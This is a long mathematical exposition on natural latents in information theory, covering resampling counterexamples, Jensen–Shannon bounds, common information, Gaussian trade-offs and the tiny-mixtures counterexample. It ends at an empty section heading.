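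For a smaller example of the problem, suppose a machine develops a fault on one day in a trillion, and the latent is whether there is a fault. A daily inspection, X1, determines this exactly. An alarm, X2, sounds whenever there is a fault, but half of its alarms are false. It leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on the two days in a trillion when it sounds, so the total error is 2 × 10⁻¹² bits.

Now resample from the alarm. If it is silent, the new latent is "no fault", and if it sounds, we toss a fair coin. The coin will sometimes land on "fault" after a clean inspection, which never happened with the original latent. For someone who has seen only the clean inspection, this is a surprise of about 41 bits, and only the alarm can explain it. The event is very rare, but the surprise is large enough to bring the redundancy error to about 10 times the original total. Each time faults become ten times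 rarer, the ratio rises by another 0.8 or so. (The theorem assumes that no probability is exactly zero, but replacing the zeros here with small enough probabilities barely changes the ratio.)

The resampling theorem was false, and Wentworth and Lorell initially put more than 80% probability on this being "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". Gillen was more optimistic, having found no counterexample to the larger conjecture in a week of searching. The best deterministic latent had always been within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic one.

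### Jensen–Shannon divergence

In October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling does preserve both redundancy and mediation if we measure the errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions U and V with average M = (U + V)/2, this is

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V, then shows you one draw from the chosen distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information the draw gives you about the toss, so it can't exceed 1 bit. It is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from U to V is never more than the distance from U to a third distribution plus the distance from there to V. The withdrawn proof needed a distance with that property, and the KL divergence does not provide one.

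Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original latent's redundancy errors on this measure for X1 and X2, respectively, and let ε_med be its mediation error. Resampling the latent from X1 reduces the redundancy error for X1 to zero. The redundancy error for X2 is then at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². Neither error can exceed 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

With the faulty machine, the redundancy error after resampling is about 0.9 times the original, however rare the faults are. Each distribution is compared with an average that includes it, so no outcome can be more than twice as likely under the distribution as under the average, which limits the log-ratio for any outcome to 1 bit.

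Lorell's result fixes only the resampling step. The resampled latent still contains randomness of its own, and a small Jensen–Shannon error does not guarantee a small error in the entropies that the translation theorem uses. Lorell was also unsure whether there was a principled reason to prefer the new measure.

### The search for a worst case

Gillen and Harwood kept using the original measures. Harwood pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two simple deterministic latents are always available: a constant, whose only error is I(X1; X2), and a copy of X1, whose only error is H(X1 | X2). The copy has a small error when the observables nearly determine each other, and the constant has a small error when they are nearly independent.

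The difficult cases lie in between. Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. A constant and a copy now each have a total error of 0.5 bits, and no other deterministic latent does better. A stochastic latent can do better. Suppose that when the two bits agree, it takes their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise, and that when they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 each, for a total of 0.275. The best deterministic latent's total error is 1.82 times as large.

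That was the largest ratio Gillen and Harwood reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Long searches over observables with three values each gave ratios of around 1.79, but their optimiser often got stuck on these cases, and larger cases would have been even harder. Gillen and Harwood had no general proof.

One attempted approach was to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of the constant and the two copies. A commenter gave a counterexample showing that this fails in general: two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while a constant or a copy has an error of k bits.

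### The conjecture proved

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, using language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* states the result in terms of total error, the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. There is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent over them, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times as large. One commenter had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before Lorell's post appeared and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version.

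Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Commenters soon lowered it to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually below 7, again with proofs in Lean. A computer-assisted proof shows that C must be greater than 2, so the ratio of 1.82 was not the worst case. Lean proofs also cover more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

A stronger version, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors grow, is false. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, produced a counterexample for one commenter. It uses the fair bit and its noisy copy again, with a latent that reveals X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. This latent has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant. A deterministic latent that mediates as well therefore cannot be constant, and every non-constant one has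 a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, which is 100 times as large. Revealing X1 less often makes this ratio as large as we like. A stochastic latent can be a random mixture of two deterministic ones, which a deterministic latent cannot imitate. Allowing even a small fixed increase in the mediation error removes the problem.

### What Alice and Bob can translate

If the conjecture had been false, some good stochastic latents would have had no good deterministic counterpart. Alice and Bob might then have met only the loosest standard of equivalence, under which Bob can use his own latent to sample a stand-in for Alice's that predicts the data nearly as well, but cannot work out the actual value of hers. Lorell's Jensen–Shannon result would not have changed this, because resampling leaves the latent stochastic.

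Since the conjecture is true, Alice can replace a good stochastic latent A with a deterministic counterpart A*, and the ordinary theorem applies to A*. Suppose A has a total error of 0.01 bits and Bob's latent mediates to within 0.01 bits. With C below 7, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about A*, so his best guess is wrong at most 4% of the time. With C at 1,771, the same calculation would have allowed nearly 18 bits of uncertainty, too much for the bound to be useful. The guarantee covers only A*, and Bob still can't recover any private noise in A. Alice may also have trouble finding A*, and Lorell still wanted a constructive proof that would show how to build it.

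For the coin machine, the general bound is still too loose to help. Alice's p has a total error of 1 bit, so there must be a deterministic latent with a total error below 7 bits, but a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The bound rules out the constant only when each batch has more than about 76,000 flips.

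## How much error approximate latents must carry

Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the coin machine, yet every latent in its table has a large error in one column or the other. A better choice of latent would help, but the observables limit how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together, even when the agents agree completely. In the 1970s, information theorists worked out the two extreme cases, where one kind of error is zero.

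### What two observers can extract, and what explains everything

In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two observers can extract from separate observations if their answers must always agree. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates the question with two traffic-monitoring systems at a road junction. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". A third system has to convert both sets of labels into a common set so that the two converted labels for an object always match. Calling everything "object" would work, but the most detailed set that works is "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

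The Gács–Körner common information K is the entropy of the finest labelling of this kind:

K(X1; X2) = the largest H(W) such that W = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

W is an exact redund, so K is the entropy of the maximal redund. If the observables have finitely many values, we can find the maximal redund by writing the values of X1 on the left and those of X2 on the right, then drawing a line between each pair that can occur together. A label that can be computed from either observable alone must be the same at both ends of every line, so the maximal redund, which is the finest such label, gives each connected cluster its own value.

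Two years later Aaron Wyner started from explanation instead. Suppose two microphones record one speaker, and each adds noise of its own. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the recordings are independent given the voice. The Wyner common information C is the least that an exact mediator can reveal about the observables:

C(X1; X2) = the smallest I(X1, X2; W) such that X1 and X2 are independent given W.

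Wyner gave this quantity, C, two practical meanings on an opening page that Tan (2021) reproduces in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*. First, when a sender compresses a long series of pairs (X1, X2) into one stream for both receivers and one private stream for each, using no more bits in total than necessary, C is the lowest possible rate for the shared stream. Second, C is the rate at which two separate machines need common random bits for one to produce X1 and the other X2 with approximately the right joint distribution.

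Mutual information lies between the two quantities:

K(X1; X2) ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C(X1; X2).

If both observers can compute W, then X1 reveals at least H(W) bits about X2, which gives the left-hand inequality. If W mediates, everything X1 reveals about X2 must come through W, so W carries at least I(X1; X2) bits. Actual variables attain K and C, but often no variable captures exactly the mutual information. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) cites Gács and Körner's observation that we generally can't split two observables into two private parts and a common part that encodes exactly the bits they share.

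If an exact natural latent Λ exists, all three quantities are equal. Because Λ is a redund, I(X1; X2) = H(Λ) + I(X1; X2 | Λ), and because it mediates, the last term is zero. The observables therefore share exactly H(Λ) bits. Both observers can extract all of them, and Λ explains the dependence with no additional bits. Conversely, if K equals the mutual information, the observables are independent given the maximal redund, which is then a natural latent. Karakasis and Saad note that both inequalities are strict in every other case. For the two printers wired to a hidden switch, K, I and C are all 1 bit if the switch is equally likely to be up or down.

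As observables are added beyond two, K never increases and C never decreases. Karakasis and Saad discuss an example in which three independent fair bits U, V and T form the observables (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U). Each pair of observables has an exact natural latent, the bit that both contain. But no bit appears in all three, so K for the trio is 0, while a variable that explains all the dependence must carry all 3 bits. Having an exact natural latent for every pair therefore does not guarantee one for all three observables.

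### Noisy bits

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 an exact copy. All three quantities are 1 bit. Now suppose that 1% of the time a fresh fair bit replaces the copy, so X2 differs from X1 0.5% of the time. Every combination of values is now possible, so the drawing has a single cluster, and any label that always agrees must be constant.

| Relation of X2 to X1 | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
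| Copy with 1% replacement | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Copy with 10% of bits flipped | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

A little noise destroys all the extractable information but hardly any of the mutual information. For the copy with 10% flips, Wyner's simplest mediator is a hidden fair bit, and X1 and X2 are each copies of it with a 5.3% error rate. The errors are independent, so X1 and X2 differ 10% of the time. To fully explain the dependence between X1 and X2, the hidden bit must carry 0.873 bits about them, which is 0.342 bits more than their mutual information.

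Collecting more pairs does not help. Hans Witsenhausen studied the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. Under mild conditions, K is positive only if the maximal correlation is 1. With 1% replacement noise it is 0.99, even across a million independent pairs. If Alice condensed a million values of X1 into one fair bit, and Bob did the same with the matching values of X2, their bits would still disagree at least 0.5% of the time. Larger batches of coin flips do help, because all the flips share one hidden bias, whereas the noisy pairs are independent of each other.

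Allowing the latent some randomness of its own doesn't help either. Kleinman and colleagues relaxed the definition of K to require only that both observables give the same probabilities for the latent. But both observers can then compute those probabilities exactly, so the probabilities must be constant where K is 0. Kleinman and colleagues also trained a neural network on pairs of synthetic images, with a penalty for mismatched probabilities. The network separated features shared by both images, such as shape and size, from features private to one, such as colour. This is good evidence that a network can find an exact common part, but the researchers had built one into the images.

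### The sum rule

*Introduction* opened a 2026 series of posts on natural latents for Gaussian variables, which follow the familiar bell curve. The most general result in the series is an identity that connects the errors of a latent to Wyner's problem. It holds for any latent Λ over any two observables, Gaussian or not:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(X1, X2; Λ) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, in their stochastic form. The right side is the latent's information about the observables, minus their mutual information, plus the mediation error. The proof uses only the chain rule, which lets us count the information from two sources one source at a time.

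1. X1 and X2 together reveal I(X1, X2; Λ) bits about the latent. Counting X2 first, we get I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(X1, X2; Λ) − I(X2; Λ).
2. Now consider what X1 and Λ together reveal about X2. Counting X1 first, this is I(X1; X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1). Counting Λ first, it is I(X2; Λ) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).
3. The two counts are equal, so I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(X2; Λ) + I(X1; X2 | Λ) − I(X1; X2).
4. Adding the results of steps 1 and 3 cancels I(X2; Λ) and leaves the sum rule.

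We can check this with Alice's bias p, which carries about 4.9 bits of information about her two batches of flips. The batches share 3.9 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the two redundancy errors should add up to 1 bit. They do, since each is 0.5 bits.

The rule implies that an exact mediator's redundancy errors add up to the information it carries beyond the mutual information I. Since no exact mediator carries less than C, the smallest possible sum is C − I. This is 0.342 bits for the copy with 10% flips, or 0.171 for each observable. With 1% replacement noise, it is only 0.04 bits, or 0.02 for each. Slight noise therefore does less damage than the drop in K from 1 bit to 0 suggests. It eliminates the exact natural latent but leaves a very good approximate one.

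If we require zero redundancy error instead, the latent can carry at most K bits. For the noisy copies, K is zero, so the latent carries no information and the mediation error equals the full mutual information.

Most useful latents lie between these extremes. Suppose we allow a mediation error of up to γ bits, and let Cγ be the least information a latent can then carry, which generalizes Wyner's question. The smallest possible sum of redundancy errors is Cγ − I + γ. Every pair of observables therefore has an exact trade-off curve between the two kinds of error, but we can rarely write it down. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) notes that most distributions had no explicit formula for Cγ, including the noisy bit, which had only a bound and a conjecture.

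### Two thermometers

Gaussian variables are the main exception. Suppose two thermometers hang in a room, and each reading is the true temperature plus an independent error, all of them Gaussian. If the readings have a correlation ρ of 0.9, then 90% of the variance in each reading comes from the temperature and 10% from the error. The maximal correlation of two Gaussian variables is just the size of their ordinary correlation, so K is zero unless the readings determine each other perfectly. The other two quantities are

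I = ½ log₂ [1/(1−ρ²)] and C = ½ log₂ [(1+ρ)/(1−ρ)].

The true temperature is the simplest exact mediator. Since C − I = log₂(1+ρ), the sum rule and the symmetry of the set-up imply that the temperature's redundancy error is ½ log₂(1+ρ) for each reading. This error is 0.46 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1.

We can also get this figure directly. A second reading reduces the variance left after the first by a factor of 1+ρ. If both thermometers are very good, this factor is nearly 2, because averaging two equally reliable measurements halves the variance. Halving the variance provides half a bit of information about the temperature, however small the variance was.

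Tolerating some mediation error brings the redundancy errors down. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found a closed formula for Cγ, and proved that no latent of any kind can improve on the best Gaussian one. Substituting their formula into the sum rule gives the trade-off curve. Let α be the correlation that the readings still have once the latent is given. The mediation error is then γ = ½ log₂ [1/(1−α²)], and the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

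½ log₂ [(1+ρ)/(1+α)].

A latent that treats the two readings alike can achieve this minimum for both at once. This latent is the true temperature when α is zero and a constant when α equals ρ. The redundancy error falls fastest near exact mediation. For thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, which share 1.2 bits, leaving 0.01 bits unexplained lowers the redundancy error from 0.46 to 0.38 bits. Leaving 0.1 bits (8% of the shared information) unexplained nearly halves it, to 0.24 bits.

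The largest of the three errors is smallest when the mediation error equals the redundancy errors, which happens at α = ρ/(1+ρ). As the correlation ρ approaches 1, α approaches ½ and each error approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. The table gives figures in bits for several correlations.

| Correlation | Mutual information | Redundancy error at exact mediation | Best balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
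| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 (identical readings) | infinite | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the errors rise as the thermometers improve, but fall abruptly to zero when the readings coincide. If the two readings are always identical, we can use the reading itself as the latent, and either thermometer gives it exactly. If they differ at all, the latent has to account for a dependence that extends down to the scale of the remaining noise, where a second reading is always useful.

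The jump has little practical importance. Suppose the room's temperature typically varies by 5 degrees and the correlation is 0.9999. One reading determines the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees, and two readings to within about 0.035. That improvement is worth half a bit, but nobody would say that the owners of the two thermometers had different ideas of the temperature. The errors also shrink relative to the information the readings share as the correlation rises. The best balanced latent leaves 0.08 of 0.21 bits unexplained at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.21 of 6.14 bits at 0.9999.

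Weakly related observables are therefore the more serious difficulty. At a correlation of 0.5, a latent that gives the full explanation must carry a redundancy error of 0.29 bits for each reading, which is more information than the readings share. If we minimise the sum of all three errors along the curve, the best latent is a constant for any correlation up to 0.5. Harwood described a similar threshold in a different family of distributions. Once the observables were related weakly enough, small changes to a constant latent only made it worse, and the best stochastic latents had no advantage over deterministic ones.

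### Coins, dice and discrete concepts

The half-bit limit holds for the bias of the coin machine as well as in the Gaussian case, because a second batch of flips acts like a second thermometer. The redundancy error of the bias is 0.20 bits for single flips, 0.42 bits with ten flips in each batch, and practically half a bit with a thousand.

The redundancy error is larger for a biased six-sided die, at about 2.5 bits. The die's bias consists of five independent probabilities, since the sixth is determined by the others, and a second long run of rolls halves the variance for each of the five, which contributes half a bit each. The error is likewise half a bit per quantity in most models in which we estimate a fixed set of continuous quantities from independent data.

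This minimum error doesn't apply to discrete latents. When one observable is a noisy copy of a fair bit, the redundancy error of Wyner's hidden bit falls smoothly to zero as the copy becomes more accurate. The error is 0.171 bits when the flip probability is 10% and 0.02 bits when it is 0.5%. This happens because a hidden variable with two values has no finer detail for a second observation to reveal. Whether a switch is up can therefore come as close to being an exact natural latent as the noise permits, but the exact value of a bias cannot.

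### Several features at once

Real observations usually overlap in several ways. Two views of an object might match closely in colour, less closely in size, and hardly at all in texture. For Gaussian observables with many components, a change of coordinates turns the problem into a set of independent pairs, each with its own correlation. Sula and Gastpar found how the best latent divides a given mediation error among the pairs. It reduces every correlation above a common level to that level and leaves weaker correlations unchanged. *Introduction* calls this level a "waterline".

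Suppose the three features have correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the waterline is 0.4. The latent describes the first two features just well enough to leave a correlation of 0.4 in each, and omits the third. It leaves 0.28 of the 1.71 shared bits unexplained and has a redundancy error of 0.36 bits for each view. Fully explaining all three features would raise that error to 0.98 bits. If we raise the waterline to 0.7, the latent omits the second feature too.

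*Introduction* combines this with the fact that correlations tend to weaken with distance, and predicts that shared concepts will lose components one at a time instead of blurring. The formulas support only part of this prediction. The number of features in the latent does fall in steps, but the latent also becomes less precise about the features that remain. With the waterline at 0.4, it carries 1.5 bits about the strongest feature, compared with 2.1 bits in a full explanation. The information about a feature also falls gradually to zero before the feature disappears, so it might be hard to distinguish losing components from blurring in an experiment on real representations. *Introduction* describes the Gaussian setting as a toy case and says it is unclear how much it reveals about the general one.

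### What a translation can still guarantee

The translation theorem bounds how much of Alice's latent can be missing from Bob's. The bound is Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors, and the trade-off curve shows how small that sum can be.

Suppose Alice's latent is the true temperature and the readings have a correlation of 0.9. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent adds at most 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.93 bits to his predictions about the readings. No theorem could lower this guarantee below 0.46 bits, because Bob might use the first reading as his latent. That reading is an exact mediator, and what Alice's latent adds to it is by definition one of her redundancy errors. The best possible guarantee therefore lies between 0.46 and 0.93 bits. If Alice switches to the balanced latent, the range drops to between 0.18 and 0.37 bits, but her latent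 then leaves 0.18 bits of the dependence unexplained. At the far end of the curve, her latent is a constant, so the range shrinks to zero.

When both agents use balanced latents, the bound in each direction is three times the balanced error. With very good thermometers, the bound is about 0.62 bits and the readings share 6 bits or more, so the theorem guarantees that most of the content carries over. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 0.25 bits but the readings share only 0.21 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the content carries over.

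These limits apply to a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, but a particular Bob may do much better. The figures also use the loosest standard of equivalence, because specifying the exact value of a continuous latent would take infinitely many bits. Replacing such a latent with a good deterministic one avoids this problem, but Lorell's proof in *Redux* covers only observables with finitely many values. *Introduction* states that the trade-off curve settles the Gaussian case.

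### Different views and different probabilities

The series on Gaussian latents illustrates its results with two people who watch one room through different cameras. Alice sees only X1 and Bob sees only X2. The redundancy error is the part of a shared concept that one of them can't work out without the other's camera. The series concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept.

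This conclusion is too strong because it treats uncertainty about a latent's value as a difference between latents. Two people who read different thermometers may give slightly different estimates of the temperature. But if both have the same probabilities for the temperature and the two readings, they have the same latent in mind, and would agree exactly on its value if they pooled their readings. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice and Bob both model X1 and X2, rather than one observable each, and redundancy is a property of the latent that determines whether it will translate into an unknown model.

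Pooling observations may not lead agents with different probabilities to the same latent. Suppose Bob suspects that both thermometers came from the same badly calibrated batch. For Bob, the true temperature does not mediate between the readings, because an error in one is evidence of a similar error in the other. His simplest mediator is the temperature plus the common calibration error. Alice and Bob could both see both thermometers and still explain the readings with different latents. If Bob also expects the readings to agree more closely than Alice does, their predictive distributions differ as well, and the theorem no longer applies.

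## When predictions agree only approximately: the tiny-mixtures counterexample

Two people who build their models separately will almost never give exactly the same probabilities to everything they can both observe, so the translation theorem would be much more useful if it tolerated small differences. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth posted in June 2024, begins with a hoped-for theorem that if the KL divergences between two agents' predictive distributions are at most ε, their natural latents carry the same information about the observables, to within some multiple of ε.

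The KL divergence is a natural choice here because it measures relative accuracy. If Alice's distribution P is correct and Bob's is Q, then D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits Bob needs to record an observation using a code based on his predictions. A theorem of this kind would therefore apply wherever Alice's forecasts were only slightly better than Bob's, even if she had far more computing power and a model he could never run. Each would then have a counterpart to the other's natural latents.

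The claim is false, and two simple distributions are enough to refute it.

### A channel that copies or scrambles

A channel takes in a string of a million random bits, X1, and puts out another string of a million bits, X2. Under the distribution P0 the channel copies, so X2 = X1. Under Q0 it scrambles, so X2 is a random string with no relation to X1. Alice is nearly certain that the channel copies and Bob is nearly certain that it scrambles, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a million billion:

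P = (1 − 2^−50) P0 + 2^−50 Q0

Q = 2^−50 P0 + (1 − 2^−50) Q0

Each of these is a tiny mixture, a distribution that gives a very small probability to a second, very different distribution.

We can compute both divergences from the pairs of strings that each agent expects:

1. Alice expects the strings to match. She gives any particular matching pair a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Bob gives it about 2^−1,000,050, because he considers copying so unlikely. The log of the ratio is 50, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits.
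2. Bob expects the strings to differ. He gives any particular mismatched pair a probability of about 2^−2,000,000, and Alice gives it about 2^−2,000,050. D(Q‖P) is therefore also about 50 bits.

The two agents predict with nearly the same accuracy. If the channel copies, Alice needs a million bits to record a pair of strings and Bob needs 1,000,050, or 0.005% more.

Alice can use X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and she can read it off X1 without error. She can also read it off X2, except in the one case in 2^50 where the channel scrambles and a million bits are missing. Her redundancy error for X2 is therefore about 2^−50 × 1,000,000, or 9 × 10^−10 bits. Bob can use a constant (the empty latent), which is perfectly redundant. Its mediation error is the mutual information between the strings under Q, also about 9 × 10^−10 bits.

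Both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's carries a million bits about the observables and Bob's carries none.

The same construction works for a channel of n bits and a mixing probability of 2^−m. The divergences are then about m bits, the naturality errors are about n × 2^−m bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If we set n = 2^(m/2), the errors shrink as m grows while the difference between the latents grows exponentially, so no bound on that difference proportional to the divergence can hold. With m = 100, for example, the divergences are about 100 bits, the latents are natural to within 10^−15 bits, and they differ by about 10^15 bits.

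### Why the divergence stays small

Without the mixing, the divergence would have been large enough to reveal the problem. D(P0‖Q0) is a million bits, the same as the gap between the latents, and D(Q0‖P0) is infinite because P0 assigns probability zero to mismatched strings. Mixing changes this because D(P0‖Q) is at most log₂(1/w) bits for any distribution Q that includes P0 with weight w. By setting aside a probability of 2^−50 for copying, Bob limits his expected loss to 50 bits, however long the strings are.

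However, Alice's and Bob's distributions are far apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Alice gives the event "the strings match" a probability of 1 − 2^−50 and Bob gives it about 2^−50, so the distance is almost 1, the maximum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lorell used to rescue resampling, is also close to its maximum of 1 bit.

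Each latent also fails badly under the other agent's predictions, as the table shows. All figures are in bits.

| Latent and error | Under Alice's P | Under Bob's Q |
|---|---|---|
| X1: redundancy error for X2 | 9 × 10^−10 | about 1,000,000 |
| Empty latent: mediation error | about 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^−10 |

A naturality error is an average weighted by the agent's probabilities, so a latent can fail completely in some situation and still have a tiny error if the agent considers that situation very unlikely. In this counterexample, Bob expects the situation that Alice considers very unlikely.

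This problem differs from the fragility of the Gács–Körner common information under slight noise, although *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* treats them as the same. Both involve rare events that break an otherwise perfect match, but noise destroys only the exact natural latent. Alice and Bob each have an excellent approximate latent, but neither latent remains good under the other agent's probabilities.

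*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a July 2026 post in the series on Gaussian latents, also placed the hard cases of the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture in "tiny-mixtures territory", which Gaussian methods could not handle. Lorell proved the conjecture a month later, including these cases, but the proof compares two latents under a single distribution, so it does not help agents who disagree.

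### Transferring a factorization

Wentworth and Lorell's factorization transfer rule carries conditions from one distribution to another. If Q satisfies an arrow diagram exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the same diagram to within ε. The proof splits D(P‖Q) into one term for each variable. Each term compares P's probabilities for the variable, given all the earlier variables, with Q's probabilities given only its parents in the diagram. Replacing Q's probabilities with those that P gives from the same parents cannot worsen the fit. The divergence that remains is P's own error on the diagram, so that error is at most D(P‖Q).

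The rule requires the two strings to be exactly independent under Q. If they were, it would imply that they share at most 50 bits under P, but they share about a million. Their departure from independence is only 9 × 10^−10 bits under Q, but to use the rule we would have to average that departure over the pairs Alice expects. For a matching pair, the log of the ratio between Bob's probability for the pair and the product of his separate probabilities for the two strings is 999,950 bits. Adding the 50 bits of divergence gives the million bits shared under P.

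The hoped-for theorem is true when Bob's latent mediates exactly, and factorization transfer helps prove it. Suppose we draw data from Alice's distribution and then draw Bob's latent from the data by his own rule. The resulting distribution still diverges from Bob's full model by 50 bits, so his latent mediates to within 50 bits under Alice's predictions. The three-error inequality then implies that Bob's latent leaves at most about 50 of the million bits of Alice's latent uncertain. An exact mediator has to account for the possibility of copying, however unlikely Bob thinks it is, and the empty latent does not.

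### Whether KL divergence is the right distance

One response to the counterexample is that Alice's and Bob's distributions were never close. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but as evidence it corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* mentions this response, but Wentworth was reluctant to give up the KL divergence because he hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics and needed global, information-theoretic bounds to do so.

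If we measure disagreement by total variation instead, a version of the theorem still holds. Suppose Alice's latent can be read off X1 or X2, and she expects the two readings to disagree with probability δ. Let t be the total variation distance between the agents' predictions.

1. Bob must expect the readings to disagree with probability at most δ + t, since no event's probability differs by more than t between the agents.
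2. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the two readings are independent given that latent. Two independent readings cannot agree with a higher probability than that of the likeliest value of either one.
3. Bob's best guess at Alice's latent is therefore wrong with probability at most δ + t, by his own reckoning. If his latent has a mediation error of ε_med bits, this adds at most √(0.35 ε_med).

Pinsker's inequality limits t to √(0.35 D), where D is the KL divergence in bits. A divergence of 0.01 bits therefore adds at most 6 percentage points to Bob's chance of error. The inequality gives no useful limit above about 2.9 bits, so it doesn't help with the channel, where D is 50 bits.

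The bound applies to the coin machine. If Bob's urn starts with two balls of each colour, his predictions are at most 0.3 bits from Alice's, and the total variation distance is at most 0.19. Alice expects the majority results of the two batches to disagree a little under 2% of the time. The bound therefore limits Bob's error in guessing her majority result to about 21%. This is loose, since the true figure is a little under 3%, but it is enough to rule out a tiny-mixtures failure here.

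Total variation also has drawbacks. It limits how often Bob guesses wrong, but not how many bits he is missing when he does. Unlike KL divergence, it also doesn't add up across independent systems. With a hundred coin machines, each with its own urn or coin, the KL divergence between the agents would be about 30 bits, but the total variation distance would be close to 1. The bound would still hold for each machine but would be useless for all of them together.

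A commenter suggested a distance based on action. We use concepts to decide what to do, so two distributions should count as close if they lead to similar policies. Such a measure must account for interventions as well as observations. It would separate the agents in the example, because Alice would use the channel to send a message and Bob would not. Nobody has yet proved a translation theorem for such a measure.

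Another commenter doubted that the example resembles the disagreements likely in practice. Two AI models trained on slightly different data, or a model and a person, probably don't differ as Alice and Bob do. They may be close on some other measure, for which a theorem could still hold. The total variation bound partly supports this, but it doesn't show whether real agents are close in total variation, which is hard to keep small when the observables are as detailed as images or long texts.

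### Whether concepts should change abruptly

Several commenters questioned whether robustness is desirable. One imagined two competing theories of how to predict neural activity in the human brain, and a new paper with an experiment that decides between them. The result might take only a few bits to state, but a researcher who read it would rightly reorganise their understanding of the brain. A large file of raw data could also convince the same researcher, as could the abstract and the authors' names. On this view, the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the system it concerns.

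Another commenter compared such cases to phase changes, where a small change in conditions produces a different kind of behaviour. The commenter thought concepts should change at such points, but would have been more comfortable if they were rare.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" because arguably small differences in predictions can make the theorems fail badly, but adds that the agents could in principle resolve such differences by experiment. This is a reasonable account of how one agent's concepts should change. If the channel has a fixed setting, a single transmission would show which agent is right, and the other should then adopt a different latent.

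It is less convincing as a defence of the failure to translate. A person can understand a concept without believing that it applies. Someone who thinks a telephone line is dead still knows what a caller means by "the message that got through". If Bob knows what copying would be, he should be able to represent Alice's concept while doubting that the channel ever copies, but the empty latent does not let him.

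One reader concluded from the counterexample that agreeing on which observables a concept concerns does not ensure that two agents share the concept, even if their predictions are close in KL divergence. The observables are out in the world, but the latent also depends on each agent's probabilities, which are internal and may be too complicated to compare.

### One latent for two hypotheses

In another reply, about how a sensible agent would build a latent, a commenter pointed out that people with two incompatible hypotheses keep a separate picture for each and try to find out which is right, rather than forming a concept suited to the weighted average.

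To turn this suggestion into a latent, let M be the message X1 if the two strings match, and the label "no match" if they don't. M is the same function of the observables for both agents. It mediates almost perfectly, because it gives both strings in full when they match, and the strings are almost exactly independent when they don't. Its only appreciable error is in redundancy. Someone who sees one string can't be quite sure that the other matches, but this uncertainty is only about 5 × 10^−14 bits under either agent's predictions.

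M is therefore a better natural latent than the ones in the counterexample. Its largest error is about 20,000 times smaller than the largest error of X1 under Alice's predictions, or of the empty latent under Bob's. If Alice and Bob both used M, they would need no translation.

The same is true of the general construction when the gap is large. For an n-bit channel with a mixing probability of 2^−m, the largest error of M is about m × 2^−m bits, compared with about n × 2^−m for the original latents. M is the better choice for Alice for any n, and for Bob when n is more than about 2m. For smaller n, Bob may prefer the empty latent, but the gap of n bits is then at most about twice the divergence. An agent who always chose the better of these latents would therefore satisfy the hoped-for bound in all these examples.

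But Bob gains less than a billionth of a bit by using M. An agent with limited memory would have good reason to discard a latent that he expects to equal "no match" almost every time. So this response saves translation only for agents who track possibilities they consider almost certainly false.

### Measuring against one true distribution

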